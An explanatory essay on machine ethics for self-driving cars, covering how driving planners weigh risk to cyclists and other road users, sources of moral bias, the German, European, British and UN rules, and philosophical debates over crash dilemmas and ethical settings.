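# Machine Ethics for Self-Driving Cars: Building Moral Rules into Driving Decisions and Reducing Their Bias

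## How a driving system makes choices, and where moral bias enters

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines follow moral rules or values. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term in 1987, and researchers held a first symposium on the subject in 2005. Self-driving cars have since become its most familiar case, because they move at speed among people who never agreed to take part. The best-known puzzle about these cars is the crash dilemma, where every available action harms someone. It comes from the trolley problem in philosophy, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

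Crash dilemmas are rare, but a self-driving car also makes moral choices in ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry needs eight, and nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time. Driving therefore always involves some risk, and whoever programs the car must decide how much is acceptable and who bears it. Goodall considers any activity that shifts risk from one person to another an ethical matter, including, for example, crossing the yellow line to give a cyclist more room.

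SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by level. A Level 4 car drives itself without human supervision within a defined area or set of conditions, as robotaxis do in several American and Chinese cities. Level 5, driving anywhere without restriction, remains a goal.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street while another car approaches from the front. Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle. Its driving system is the software and hardware that perceive the road, predict what others will do and steer. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classic design, in which separate parts do these tasks in sequence. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction forecasts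 where each object will go over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but she may swerve around an opening car door.

The planner then generates many trajectories, which are possible paths with their speeds. One stays behind the cyclist, another passes her at 25 km/h from a metre away, and another passes wider. The planner scores them all and picks one. The control system converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats a moment later.

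Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person, so each trajectory carries a separate risk for the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver. Suppose that the bicycle, the two cars and a minimal margin at each kerb leave 1.5 metres of the street's width to spare. If the planner gives the cyclist 1.2 metres of it, the two cars pass each other with 30 centimetres between them. If it splits the space evenly, each gap is 75 centimetres, which is comfortable between the cars but too close for the cyclist. Speed also shifts risk between people. Passing slowly reduces the harm if the car touches the cyclist, but it keeps the car in the oncoming driver's way for longer. The planner can also wait until the oncoming car has gone by, which delays the passenger and puts nobody in much danger unless a driver behind loses patience.

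Human drivers make the same trade, mostly without thinking about it. In *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking*, Rasch, Boda and colleagues (2020) had 18 drivers approach a robot cyclist from behind at about 70 km/h on a Swedish airfield, with a balloon car approaching in the other lane. When the balloon car was about seven seconds away, the drivers slowed down and let it pass first in 23 of 33 trials. When it was about ten seconds away, they did so in only 4 of 35. Those who went ahead of the balloon car left the cyclist roughly 36 centimetres less room when it was further out in the lane, although with so few drivers the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 69 centimetres. Rasch and colleagues read this as drivers trading the risk of a head-on crash against the risk of side-swiping the cyclist. The drivers had not been told whose safety to prefer.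 Driving at 70 km/h on an airfield differs from driving on a narrow street, but in both cases the driver has to fit between two other road users.

### The cost function

To compare trajectories the planner uses a cost function, a formula that gives each one a score, and the lowest score wins. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that should follow a desired path without jerking the wheel:

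$$J = C_1 \sum_i e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_j |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the car's distance from the desired path at moment $i$, $\delta$ is the steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights that the engineer sets. Raising $C_2$ makes the car steer more gently but lets it drift further from the path.

Nothing about this is moral yet. It becomes so once one of the terms is a person's risk, as in the planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built in Munich. For an ordinary trajectory they add up a cost for risk, a cost for discomfort and a cost for lost time. The harm part of the risk comes from a harm model, a formula that estimates how badly a collision would hurt a person:

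$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

$H$ ranges from 0 to 1, $\Delta v$ is the person's change in speed in the collision, $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs, and the constants come from American crash reports. The lighter party undergoes most of the total change in speed. If an 1,800-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, she undergoes about 95% of the total change and the car about 5%.

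In an invented example, waiting behind the cyclist scores 1 for risk and 8 for delay, while passing at once scores 4 for risk and 1 for delay. The car chooses the option with the lower weighted total. With equal weights, it passes, because passing totals 5 and waiting totals 9. If the engineer triples the weight on risk, the car waits, because waiting totals 11 and passing totals 13. The choice flips at a risk weight of about 2.3. Any weight the engineer picks therefore sets how much risk to other people the car will accept to save the passenger time, whether or not she thought of it that way.

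Whose risk goes into the sum matters just as much. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a car built mainly to protect its occupants might put little weight on pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle. On the narrow street, such a car would tend to move away from the oncoming driver and towards the cyclist.

A designer who never wants a rule traded off against other goals can write it as a constraint instead of a cost. Gerdes and Thornton match costs with consequentialism, the view that results make an action right or wrong, and constraints with deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of results. But strict constraints can leave a car stuck. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane and the software treats both lane boundaries as uncrossable, so the car stops and stays there, adding to the obstruction. With a "soft"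 constraint, which the software can break at a high cost, the car crosses the line when no traffic is coming.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the two tools. They set a maximum acceptable risk, and the planner may choose a trajectory above that limit only if no better one exists. In their example, the car stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit and staying behind would not. They leave the values of the limit and the weights open because they think road users should agree on them.

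### When there is no formula to read

Separate parts are easy to debug and replace, but errors in one part affect those that follow. If perception places a cyclist 30 centimetres closer to the kerb than she is, the car leaves her 30 centimetres less room than the planner calculated. The parts may also be optimised for different goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a perception module can score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and gives this as a reason many researchers have moved to systems trained end to end. Engineers train the parts of such a system together, using errors in the final driving to correct all of them at once. The term "end to end" no longer implies one undivided network, since the system may still have recognisable parts that are trained to improve the final plan.

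Some of these systems learn by imitating human drivers and others by trial, error and reward. In both cases, there may be no explicit weight that sets the gap left for the cyclist. Imitation also brings in human habits. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that drivers left an average of 169 centimetres and a minimum of 88 in passes recorded from a bicycle. A system that copies drivers will also learn from the closest passes unless someone removes them.

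Systems that go straight from camera images to actions offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning or steer it with explicit commands, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026). Newer models add language. One example in *DriveFoundry* (2026) pairs a scene of a heavy vehicle and two workers on the right side of the road with an instruction to pass only if the opposite side is clear and the workers stay out of the car's path, and otherwise to wait. A regulator could read and dispute a rule like that. But the words may not actually control the steering, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the link between language and action among the field's open problems.

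### Written rules, learned judgments and rules nobody wrote

In the top-down approach, designers choose a moral rule and write it into the car. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, usually of human judgments, to tell better actions from worse ones. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) takes both terms from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, along with a hybrid approach in which the machine starts with rules and then modifies them. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that whether a method counts as bottom-up or hybrid can depend on who classifies it.

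Engineers can check a written rule before the car reaches the road, but ordinary words are hard to turn into code. Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch lies across the lane. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, while a car programmed to obey the law would wait for someone to clear the road. An exception for obstructions would help, but engineers would have to define "obstruction" for a system that can never identify objects with complete certainty. A system that learns from examples avoids the need for such definitions, but it reproduces any flaws in the examples.

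A car can also follow a rule that nobody chose. Zhong and colleagues use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent, honest only in the sense that its programmers made it count correctly, whereas an explicit agent represents a principle and works out what follows from it. A car instructed to keep 1.5 metres from cyclists has a stated rule, while one that passes at 90 centimetres because its engineers put a high weight on a smooth ride has an implied rule. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, credit Lin with the point that following distances and the way a car goes round cyclists are moral choices, and they think such everyday design decisions matter more than the occasional dilemma.

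*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) argues that machines can avoid moral mistakes without simulating human moral thought. That may well be right for cars, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as mistakes.

### Three concerns

Moral guidelines are the rules a driving system should follow. They cover, for example, whether a car whose passenger is late should stay behind a cyclist for a minute or pass her with a metre to spare.

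Unethical deployment means releasing, selling or running a driving system in a way that wrongs the people it exposes to risk. A clear case would be a company that runs its cars at night knowing they often fail to see cyclists after dark. A harder case, which Goodall also takes from Lin, is a fleet that lowers road deaths overall while more cyclists die than before.

Tail-scenario safety concerns rare driving situations that developers have seldom or never seen in training or testing, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder sideways through fog. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists weather, lighting and sensor noise among the sources of such cases. Data from real roads cannot cover them all.

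One event can raise all of these concerns. Chen and colleagues imagine a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at night, cannot tell whether the shape ahead is a person, and reacts late. Helpful measures would include better sensors, a rule to slow down whenever the shape might be a person, and a limit on night driving until the first two are in place.

### Moral bias and its entry points

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, and they want anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. For example, a car that puts its passengers first is biased if all lives should count equally, but not if a car may favour the people inside it. For a driving system, the useful standard is the one its makers profess. The system is then morally biased if it systematically protects or endangers some people more than others in ways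 its stated moral rules do not justify. A planner that gives cyclists more room than lorries is not biased in this sense if its rules call for extra care around unprotected people.

Statistical error is a gap between an estimate and the facts. A perception system that misjudges distances by up to 20 centimetres in either direction, regardless of who is there, is inaccurate but not morally biased. If it misjudges distances only to people in wheelchairs, it is also morally biased. Designers may deliberately make a planner overestimate how often cyclists swerve, using a statistical bias to carry out a moral rule. Danks and London defend deliberate bias of this sort.

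Awkwardly, this definition means that a car built to put passengers first is not morally biased if its maker openly announced that rule. Anyone who objects to the car is objecting to the rule itself, which is a matter for moral guidelines.

More often the makers profess a fair aim, but bias enters through the rule they choose or the people they ask. Goodall objects that minimising total harm, though it sounds impartial, ignores equity, so one group may consistently benefit while another loses. Preference data, the records of which action people judged better, carry the prejudices of whoever answered. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that a car trained on the public's answers to crash dilemmas would have those prejudices built in. A panel made up of drivers might also judge 90 centimetres to be more than enough.

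Bias can enter a third way, when the sensors miss people. If the system fails to detect a cyclist, its cost function doesn't include the risk to her, so even fair weights can't protect her.

The harm model is a less obvious source of bias. Goodall shows that a car which minimises the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, and so penalises the careful rider. Geisslinger and colleagues found an imbalance between driver and front passenger in their crash data and made the impact areas symmetrical to reduce it. They also leave out age and sex, in line with official guidelines. This keeps the model from ranking people by such features, but probably makes it underestimate how badly a fall would injure an eighty-year-old cyclist. Danks and London explain that, in general, no system can be unbiased by every standard when a feature that designers ought not to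 use is statistically informative.

Finally, bias can enter when a car is used in places or conditions that differ from those it learned in. Danks and London give the example of a car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. It may follow Pittsburgh's customs elsewhere in the United States, and in Britain it would drive on the wrong side of the road. A system that learned about cyclists mostly in daylight may have a similar problem at night.

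These concerns require different kinds of evidence. Laws and philosophical arguments address what the car should do, while surveys and driving experiments measure what people want it to do, which may differ. Simulation tests show how a written rule shifts risk among simulated road users, and training experiments show whether a system can learn moral judgments from people or text. Audits of perception and tests of bias-reducing methods address moral bias directly, and an audit can also reveal a danger that a company should have known about before deployment. Evidence of what a company actually knew and did comes mainly from incident reports, one case at a time. Fleet crash records cover a great deal of ordinary driving but very few rare situations, so evidence on those situations has to rely on tests that engineers build for the purpose.

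## What laws, official guidelines and philosophical arguments require

In September 2016, a panel of German lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, along with an auxiliary bishop and the head of the national automobile club, met to write moral guidelines for self-driving cars. Nine months later the panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published twenty rules. Carmakers did not have to follow them, but the cabinet adopted an action plan to carry them out, as Traffic Technology Today reported, and four years later Germany made some of them law.

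### The German rules of 2017

The commission's main answer to crash dilemmas is to prevent them. It wants carmakers to use every available means, such as restricting where the cars drive, improving sensors and brakes, and programming the cars to drive defensively. It also thinks authorities should license a system only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers.

If harm is unavoidable, the car must protect human life before property or animals. The commission recognized that this rule would sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, a car might hit a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian, causing an oil spill that hurts more people than hitting the pedestrian would have. The commission kept the rule because engineers can build it now and it gives a good result in most cases.

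The commission also strictly forbids any distinction between people by personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. The same rule forbids "offsetting" victims, meaning that the car may not kill one person to save several. The commission takes this from a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on shooting down hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, since that would reduce them to mere instruments. Yet the commission adds in the same rule that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." It spends a page reconciling these two statements, which seem to contradict each other.

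The commission argues that programming a car to injure as few people as possible differs from the hijacking case because the engineer doesn't know who the victims will be, whereas the people on the plane are identifiable when someone decides to kill them. It compares the programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who those few will be. A member of the commission makes the same point in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

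The comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, a condition the commission itself sets. This is hard to meet because a rule that minimises the number of victims favours people who travel in groups over people who walk alone, who will more often be the smaller number. The rule might still lower a lone walker's risk compared with human driving, but probably not by as much as it lowers everyone else's. Another problem is that, although the engineer doesn't know who will be at risk when writing the rule, the car's sensors detect particular people when it applies the rule, just as the fighter pilot has particular people in view.

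The commission reached no consensus on this subject and recommended further study. Some members thought a different answer might be right when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. They thought it seemed reasonable to save as many as possible in that case.

The commission also did not settle what the car owes its own passenger. It holds that nobody can oblige a passenger to die for others, but also that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. These principles conflict in its own example, in which a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver would make that choice for himself. In a highly automated car, a programmer would have made it for him, perhaps correctly, and the commission objects that he would then no longer be governing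 his own life. It concludes that engineers cannot program decisions between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. That may be so, but if nobody writes a rule for the case, the car will do whatever minimises its cost function.

### What German law took over

The German Act on Autonomous Driving, passed in 2021, permits Level 4 cars in approved areas. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) call it the first comprehensive national law on the subject in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. The law requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm a legally protected interest, the system must take the importance of those interests into account, ranking human life highest. If every option would endanger a human life, the system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

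Unlike the commission's rules, these conditions bind manufacturers. But the accident-avoidance clause omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection of people who took no part in creating the risk. Kriebitz and colleagues say the clause does not settle whether a car may be programmed to minimize the number of victims, although they think it can plausibly be read as forbidding this, given the commission's view and the court's rulings. They also ask whether a car may be programmed to hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law. Breaking a traffic rule is something a person does, so it may not count as a personal characteristic. They want the state, not companies, to answer such questions.

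The act doesn't define personal characteristics either. In its official reasons, printed with the bill in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government repeats the commission's examples of age, sex and physical or mental constitution. It says it kept the clause general, as a framework for setting the software's parameters, because any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete.

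The German act is more specific than the philosophers about one everyday problem, Goodall's example of a car stuck behind a branch because it may not cross the double line. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must reject any that would endanger someone.

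Enforcing the clause on personal characteristics is harder. The manufacturer must formally declare that the car meets the technical requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the permit. According to the official reasons, the declaration is enough for a transitional period where the authority cannot yet check a requirement. An inspector can look for an age term in a written cost function, but a system trained end to end may have no such term even if it has learned to brake later for some people than for others. The clause forbids a system that "provides for" weighting people by personal characteristics, and it is unclear whether this covers weighting that nobody intended.

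For now, the act applies to few cars. An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the details of approval. The legislature last amended it in May 2026. According to Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026), a commercial robotaxi service needs approval for the vehicle and for its operating area, registration for road use, and a passenger-transport permit. In September 2026 most German projects were still trials. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had just announced that it would run tests in Munich and start a public service there towards the end of 2027.

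### The European recommendations

An expert group appointed by the European Commission took a different approach to crash dilemmas in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The report makes 20 advisory recommendations to manufacturers, lawmakers and researchers on road safety, data and algorithms, and responsibility. It carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

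The group treats a crash dilemma as an extreme case of distributing risk, which the car does all the time. It doubts that anyone can regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It would consider the car's behaviour ethical if that behaviour "emerges organically" from the way the car continually distributes risk, provided that the car aims for better road safety and for equality between categories of road users. The car would not need separate rules for emergencies. A car that already gives cyclists a fair share of safety would apply the same weights when a cyclist falls in front of it.

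This approach has a practical advantage, because a car that changes its rules when a crash becomes certain could behave very differently at a 99% chance of collision than at 100%, though the people around it are in almost the same danger. The approach also gives regulators something to measure, since a fleet distributes risk in every mile it drives and rarely meets a true dilemma. But the group doesn't say in its recommendation how equal the distribution must be, and "equality between categories" could mean equal risk per mile, per hour or per person.

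Under the recommendation on vulnerable road users, cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as everyone else, and cars should adapt to these people, not the reverse. This conflicts only slightly with the German ban on personal features, because riding a bicycle is not on the German list and the ban applies only once an accident is unavoidable. A car may therefore slow down for someone in a wheelchair or an elderly pedestrian well before any danger arises, but in Germany it may not weigh their lives differently in the crash itself.

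The group's other recommendations relevant to moral bias include independent tools for auditing driving algorithms, explanations that ordinary users can follow, and open access to data on crashes and near-crashes. The group also wants makers to show publicly that their cars improve safety compared with an agreed baseline, because it rejects the common assumption that self-driving cars will inevitably benefit society.

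A committee's guidelines for the car industry, which are also advisory, more clearly support weighing risks. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, agree that cars should be allowed to balance risks or estimated harm "at any time", provided they do so responsibly. The earlier German commission, on which Christoph Lütge also sat, was much more hesitant. The later committee thinks that no technology or policy can maximise everyone's fundamental rights at once, and that lawmakers should decide which right comes first in a conflict.

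### Britain, the UN, the United States and China

British law holds self-driving cars to the standard of a good human driver and avoids dilemmas almost entirely. The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Under the act, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In applying the test, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The act requires the statement to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

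The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The draft has no legal force until ministers issue a final version, but the act already binds them to the two aims. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would delay the cars and depart from international rules. A careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

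Critics of the standard have a point too. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they thought it too low for machines that never get tired. Many also asked what its wording means. The government has responded by listing behaviours that inspectors can test, under the headings of vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and road conditions. Respondents also suggested that cars should make transparent, risk-based decisions, which no driving test requires of a human, but the government did not make this one of its principles. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) confirms that explainability will have no separate principle.

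Unlike the German clause on human lives, the British approach covers ordinary overtaking, such as passing the cyclist on the narrow street. Respondents to the government's consultation also counted particular care around vulnerable road users as part of careful driving. But the British approach is less helpful than the German one in other ways. Good drivers differ on how much room is enough, and the act's second aim concerns road safety as a whole, so a fleet could meet it even if cyclists fared worse, as in Lin's example.

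The UN Economic Commission for Europe's forum for vehicle regulation has developed a regulation on automated driving with nearly the same standard. It would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, a structured argument that the car is free from unreasonable risk, and continued monitoring once the cars are on the road. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if the forum adopted it, so on that timetable it is not yet binding in December 2026.

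Most robotaxis drive in the United States and China. Kizilirmak reports more than 8,000 in commercial service, in over 20 cities across countries such as these two. Neither country belongs to the 1958 agreement that makes UN vehicle regulations binding on its members. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In China, cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing have passed binding local regulations alongside national vehicle standards. The state and city rules deal mostly with permits, reporting and liability.

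### Four theories and a fallen cyclist

Regulators leave most of the hard choices open, and philosophers have debated those choices for much longer than regulators have. The four main positions in the debate about self-driving cars are that the car should minimise total harm, protect whoever would be worst off, respect duties and rights, or distribute risk fairly.

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist falls in front of it, too close for the car to stop. Another car is coming the other way, and a pedestrian is walking along the pavement. The table gives an invented estimate of the expected harm to each person, from 0 for none to 100 for certain death.

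| What the car does | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes in its lane | 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Swerves onto the pavement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Swerves into the oncoming lane | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Swerves halfway and hits both | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 96 |

A car that minimises total harm drives onto the pavement, because 45 is the lowest total. The best argument for this rule, which the economist John Harsanyi developed for ethics in general, is that people would choose it if they did not know who they would be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these four people faces an average harm of about 11 if the car drives onto the pavement and 16 if it brakes. The rule also counts everyone's injuries equally. But on real roads people don't have an equal chance of being in each position. Someone who never rides in a car will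 often be the pedestrian and never the passenger, so she has no reason to accept a rule based on the average.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their own position would guard against the worst one. In his theory of justice, inequalities are acceptable only if they also benefit those who are worst off. Applied to the crash, this means making the largest individual harm as small as possible, so the car swerves into the oncoming lane, where nobody's expected harm is above 30. This choice could be justified to whoever suffers most, since every alternative would have left someone even worse off. But the rule does not consider how many people are harmed, so it would let ten people suffer a harm of 30 each to spare one person a harm of 31. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, and applying his principle to a single collision is a stretch.

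A car programmed to respect duties and rights would brake in its lane. The pedestrian and the oncoming driver had nothing to do with the danger, and swerving would use them to protect the cyclist. This is close to the commission's view that one may not sacrifice uninvolved people, and it explains why swerving onto the pavement seems wrong to many people even though it has the lowest total. But the cyclist, who did nothing wrong either, suffers the worst outcome in the table. The theory also has trouble with small risks. Every car on the road imposes some danger on people who never agreed to it, so a strict right not to be endangered would rule out driving. Defenders of rights must therefore say how much risk is permissible, which requires the weighing they had hoped to avoid.

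Fair distribution is harder to define because there are several ways to measure it. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* offers a formula that multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of inequality and adds up the results. One version measures inequality as the distance between that person's harm and the mean. If the mean is taken over the four people here, the totals are about 2,680 for braking, 1,180 for the pavement, 900 for the oncoming lane and 770 for the halfway swerve. The car chooses the halfway swerve because it has the lowest total. This spreads the harm over more people, but it also injures three people more seriously than the oncoming lane would have injured two. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, which is that pursuing equality can make some people worse off and nobody better off. Here, the cyclist's expected harm rises from 0 to 32 and the others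 gain nothing.

Fairness is a much more attractive standard when applied to a car's driving as a whole, as Bonnefon and colleagues do. A fleet that always brakes in its lane may violate nobody's rights in any single crash, but over thousands of crashes cyclists will bear most of the harm. A regulator could see that pattern and require the fleet to slow down earlier near cyclists, which would reduce every figure in the table.

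The theories don't always disagree. If the harm to the pedestrian were 70 instead of 40, minimising total harm would also send the car into the oncoming lane. The estimates are also much less certain than the table suggests. Braking and entering the oncoming lane differ by only five points in total, which is well within the error of any harm model. The German commission said in 2017 that no car could yet reliably predict the consequences of a crash. Sensors have improved since, but a car with a fraction of a second to act must still rely on uncertain predictions of how each person will move.

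Theories can also be combined. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* applies two restrictions before its Rawlsian rule. Even in a dilemma, the car must follow the traffic code and must not endanger people who were not involved in causing the situation. These restrictions rule out the pavement and both swerves, leaving only braking. The Rawlsian rule's concern for the worst-off therefore has no effect on the decision here, and the combined theory gives the same answer as duties and rights.

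### Do trolley cases mislead engineers?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers have misunderstood what moral dilemmas are for, and mainly objects to their use as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Some researchers have tested driving software on crash dilemmas and scored it by how closely it matches what most people chose, using data such as the answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey. LaCroix calls this a category mistake because the score measures agreement with the people who answered, but the researchers present it as a measure of how ethical the car is.

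LaCroix traces the trolley problem to a 1967 article about abortion by the philosopher Philippa Foot. She used trams because readers had no settled opinions about them. Foot wanted to explain why most people think it permissible to divert a tram towards one person to save five, but wrong to kill one person to save five in other ways. She answered that duties not to harm people are usually stronger than duties to help them. The case was useful because it brought out this difference in intuitions. It had no correct answer to check a machine against, and LaCroix argues that a dilemma with a known correct answer would not be a dilemma.

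Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public opinion is then the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but says it is beside the point, because researchers should still admit they are measuring opinion. He also grants that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers first agreed on the right moral theory. He worries that in practice a company could advertise its car as ethical because it scored well on a test that everyone in the field had got used to.

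This argument is convincing against benchmarks but weaker against other uses of dilemmas. An engineer can use the fallen cyclist case to see what each of the four theories commits her to, and to discover that a formula that looked reasonable on paper produces the halfway swerve, even though the case does not show that any of the theories is correct. LaCroix himself says that dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics, and he thinks philosophers should work by varying a case until intuitions change.

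Another objection to trolley cases is that they leave out most of driving. Their outcomes are certain, there are only two options, and nobody could have slowed down earlier. An engineer who trains on such cases may focus on the last half-second before a crash when her effort would save more lives if she applied it to the driving ten seconds earlier. The German commission tries to correct for this by telling carmakers to prevent dilemmas, and the European group by treating dilemmas as part of ordinary risk. Both approaches still have to consider dilemmas, because a risk weight that looks harmless in ordinary traffic may have terrible consequences in an emergency, and a designer will find that out only by working through one.

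### A car that is not a moral agent

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* rejects the assumption that a car which makes moral choices must be some kind of moral agent. It argues that a computer manipulates symbols and numbers without understanding what they mean. A computer does not learn what a cat is from an image labelled "cat", and it is even further from understanding dignity or justice. On this view, the car cannot deliberate about right and wrong, so responsibility remains with the people who design, build and deploy it, not with the car.

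The car's behaviour still needs moral limits. The chapter illustrates this with an imaginary coffee machine that has no coin slot and whose program determines whom it serves. If it always served young men and never old women, people would rightly see this as discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or sex. Its designers need to constrain what it does, which they can do without giving it a conscience.

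For cars, the proposal is called Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger the more a collision would hurt them. Designers then adjust the claims with weights called valences, which reflect what the public finds acceptable. A "profile" is the rule for settling conflicting claims. One profile gives priority to the person with the highest valence, as long as the passenger's risk is not severe. If the cyclist and the pedestrian share the highest valence, and a harm of 30 does not count as severe, this profile would favour the oncoming lane, the only choice in the table that leaves both unharmed.

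A defender of machine morality could answer that a car can reliably respect dignity without understanding it, just as a chess program can win without understanding chess. The chapter nearly agrees, since it wants machines to behave as if they were moral agents, so the two sides differ little on the engineering. They disagree more about blame, and the chapter has the stronger case there because a maker could blame the car if the car were responsible for its own choices.

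The proposal has two other problems. Its valences may depend on criteria such as age group and gender, and German law forbids weighing lives by such features. According to the chapter, valences are meant to capture vulnerability and fairness rather than popularity, but a planner that used age to decide who gets hit would break the German rule whatever the motive. The chapter also assumes that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, which it can't fully do on the narrow street. The mathematics is better than this assumption, because the valence weights apply to every manoeuvre, not only to crashes.

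The chapter concedes that choosing the valences and the profile is harder than writing the code. It describes this choice as a point where humans can exercise control, but doesn't settle which humans should do so.

### One setting for everyone, or a knob

The lawyers Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that the owner should make this decision. Their "ethical knob" has altruistic settings, which put other people first, egoistic settings, which put the car's occupants first, and an impartial setting in between. The law has long been lenient with drivers who save their own lives in an emergency by harming someone else, but a programmer who makes the same choice for strangers months in advance doesn't have that excuse. The knob returns the decision, and the responsibility for it, to a person whose life is at stake. It would also meet the commission's objection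 to the hillside car, since the passenger would have chosen for himself whether to go over the cliff.

In the same year, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a single mandatory setting. They compare personal settings to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two owners each choose an impartial or an egoistic setting, and their cars are sometimes involved in the same crash. The table shows one owner's expected harm, in invented units.

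| | The other car is impartial | The other car is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Her car is egoistic | 1 | 3 |

Each owner is safer with the egoistic setting, whatever the other does. It lowers her harm from 2 to 1 if the other owner chooses the impartial setting, and from 4 to 3 if the other chooses the egoistic one. Both therefore choose the egoistic setting and suffer a harm of 3 each, although they would suffer only 2 each if both chose the impartial one. Neither can fix this alone, because switching while the other stays egoistic raises her own harm from 3 to 4. A law that requires the impartial setting makes both of them safer, so even a selfish owner has a reason to vote for it.

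The argument is elegant because it doesn't rely on anyone being generous. But there is a dilemma only if egoistic cars harm others more than they protect their own occupants. In a crash between two cars, that is plausible but not certain, since braking hard is often best for everyone. Surveys could test whether owners would actually set the knob to egoism.

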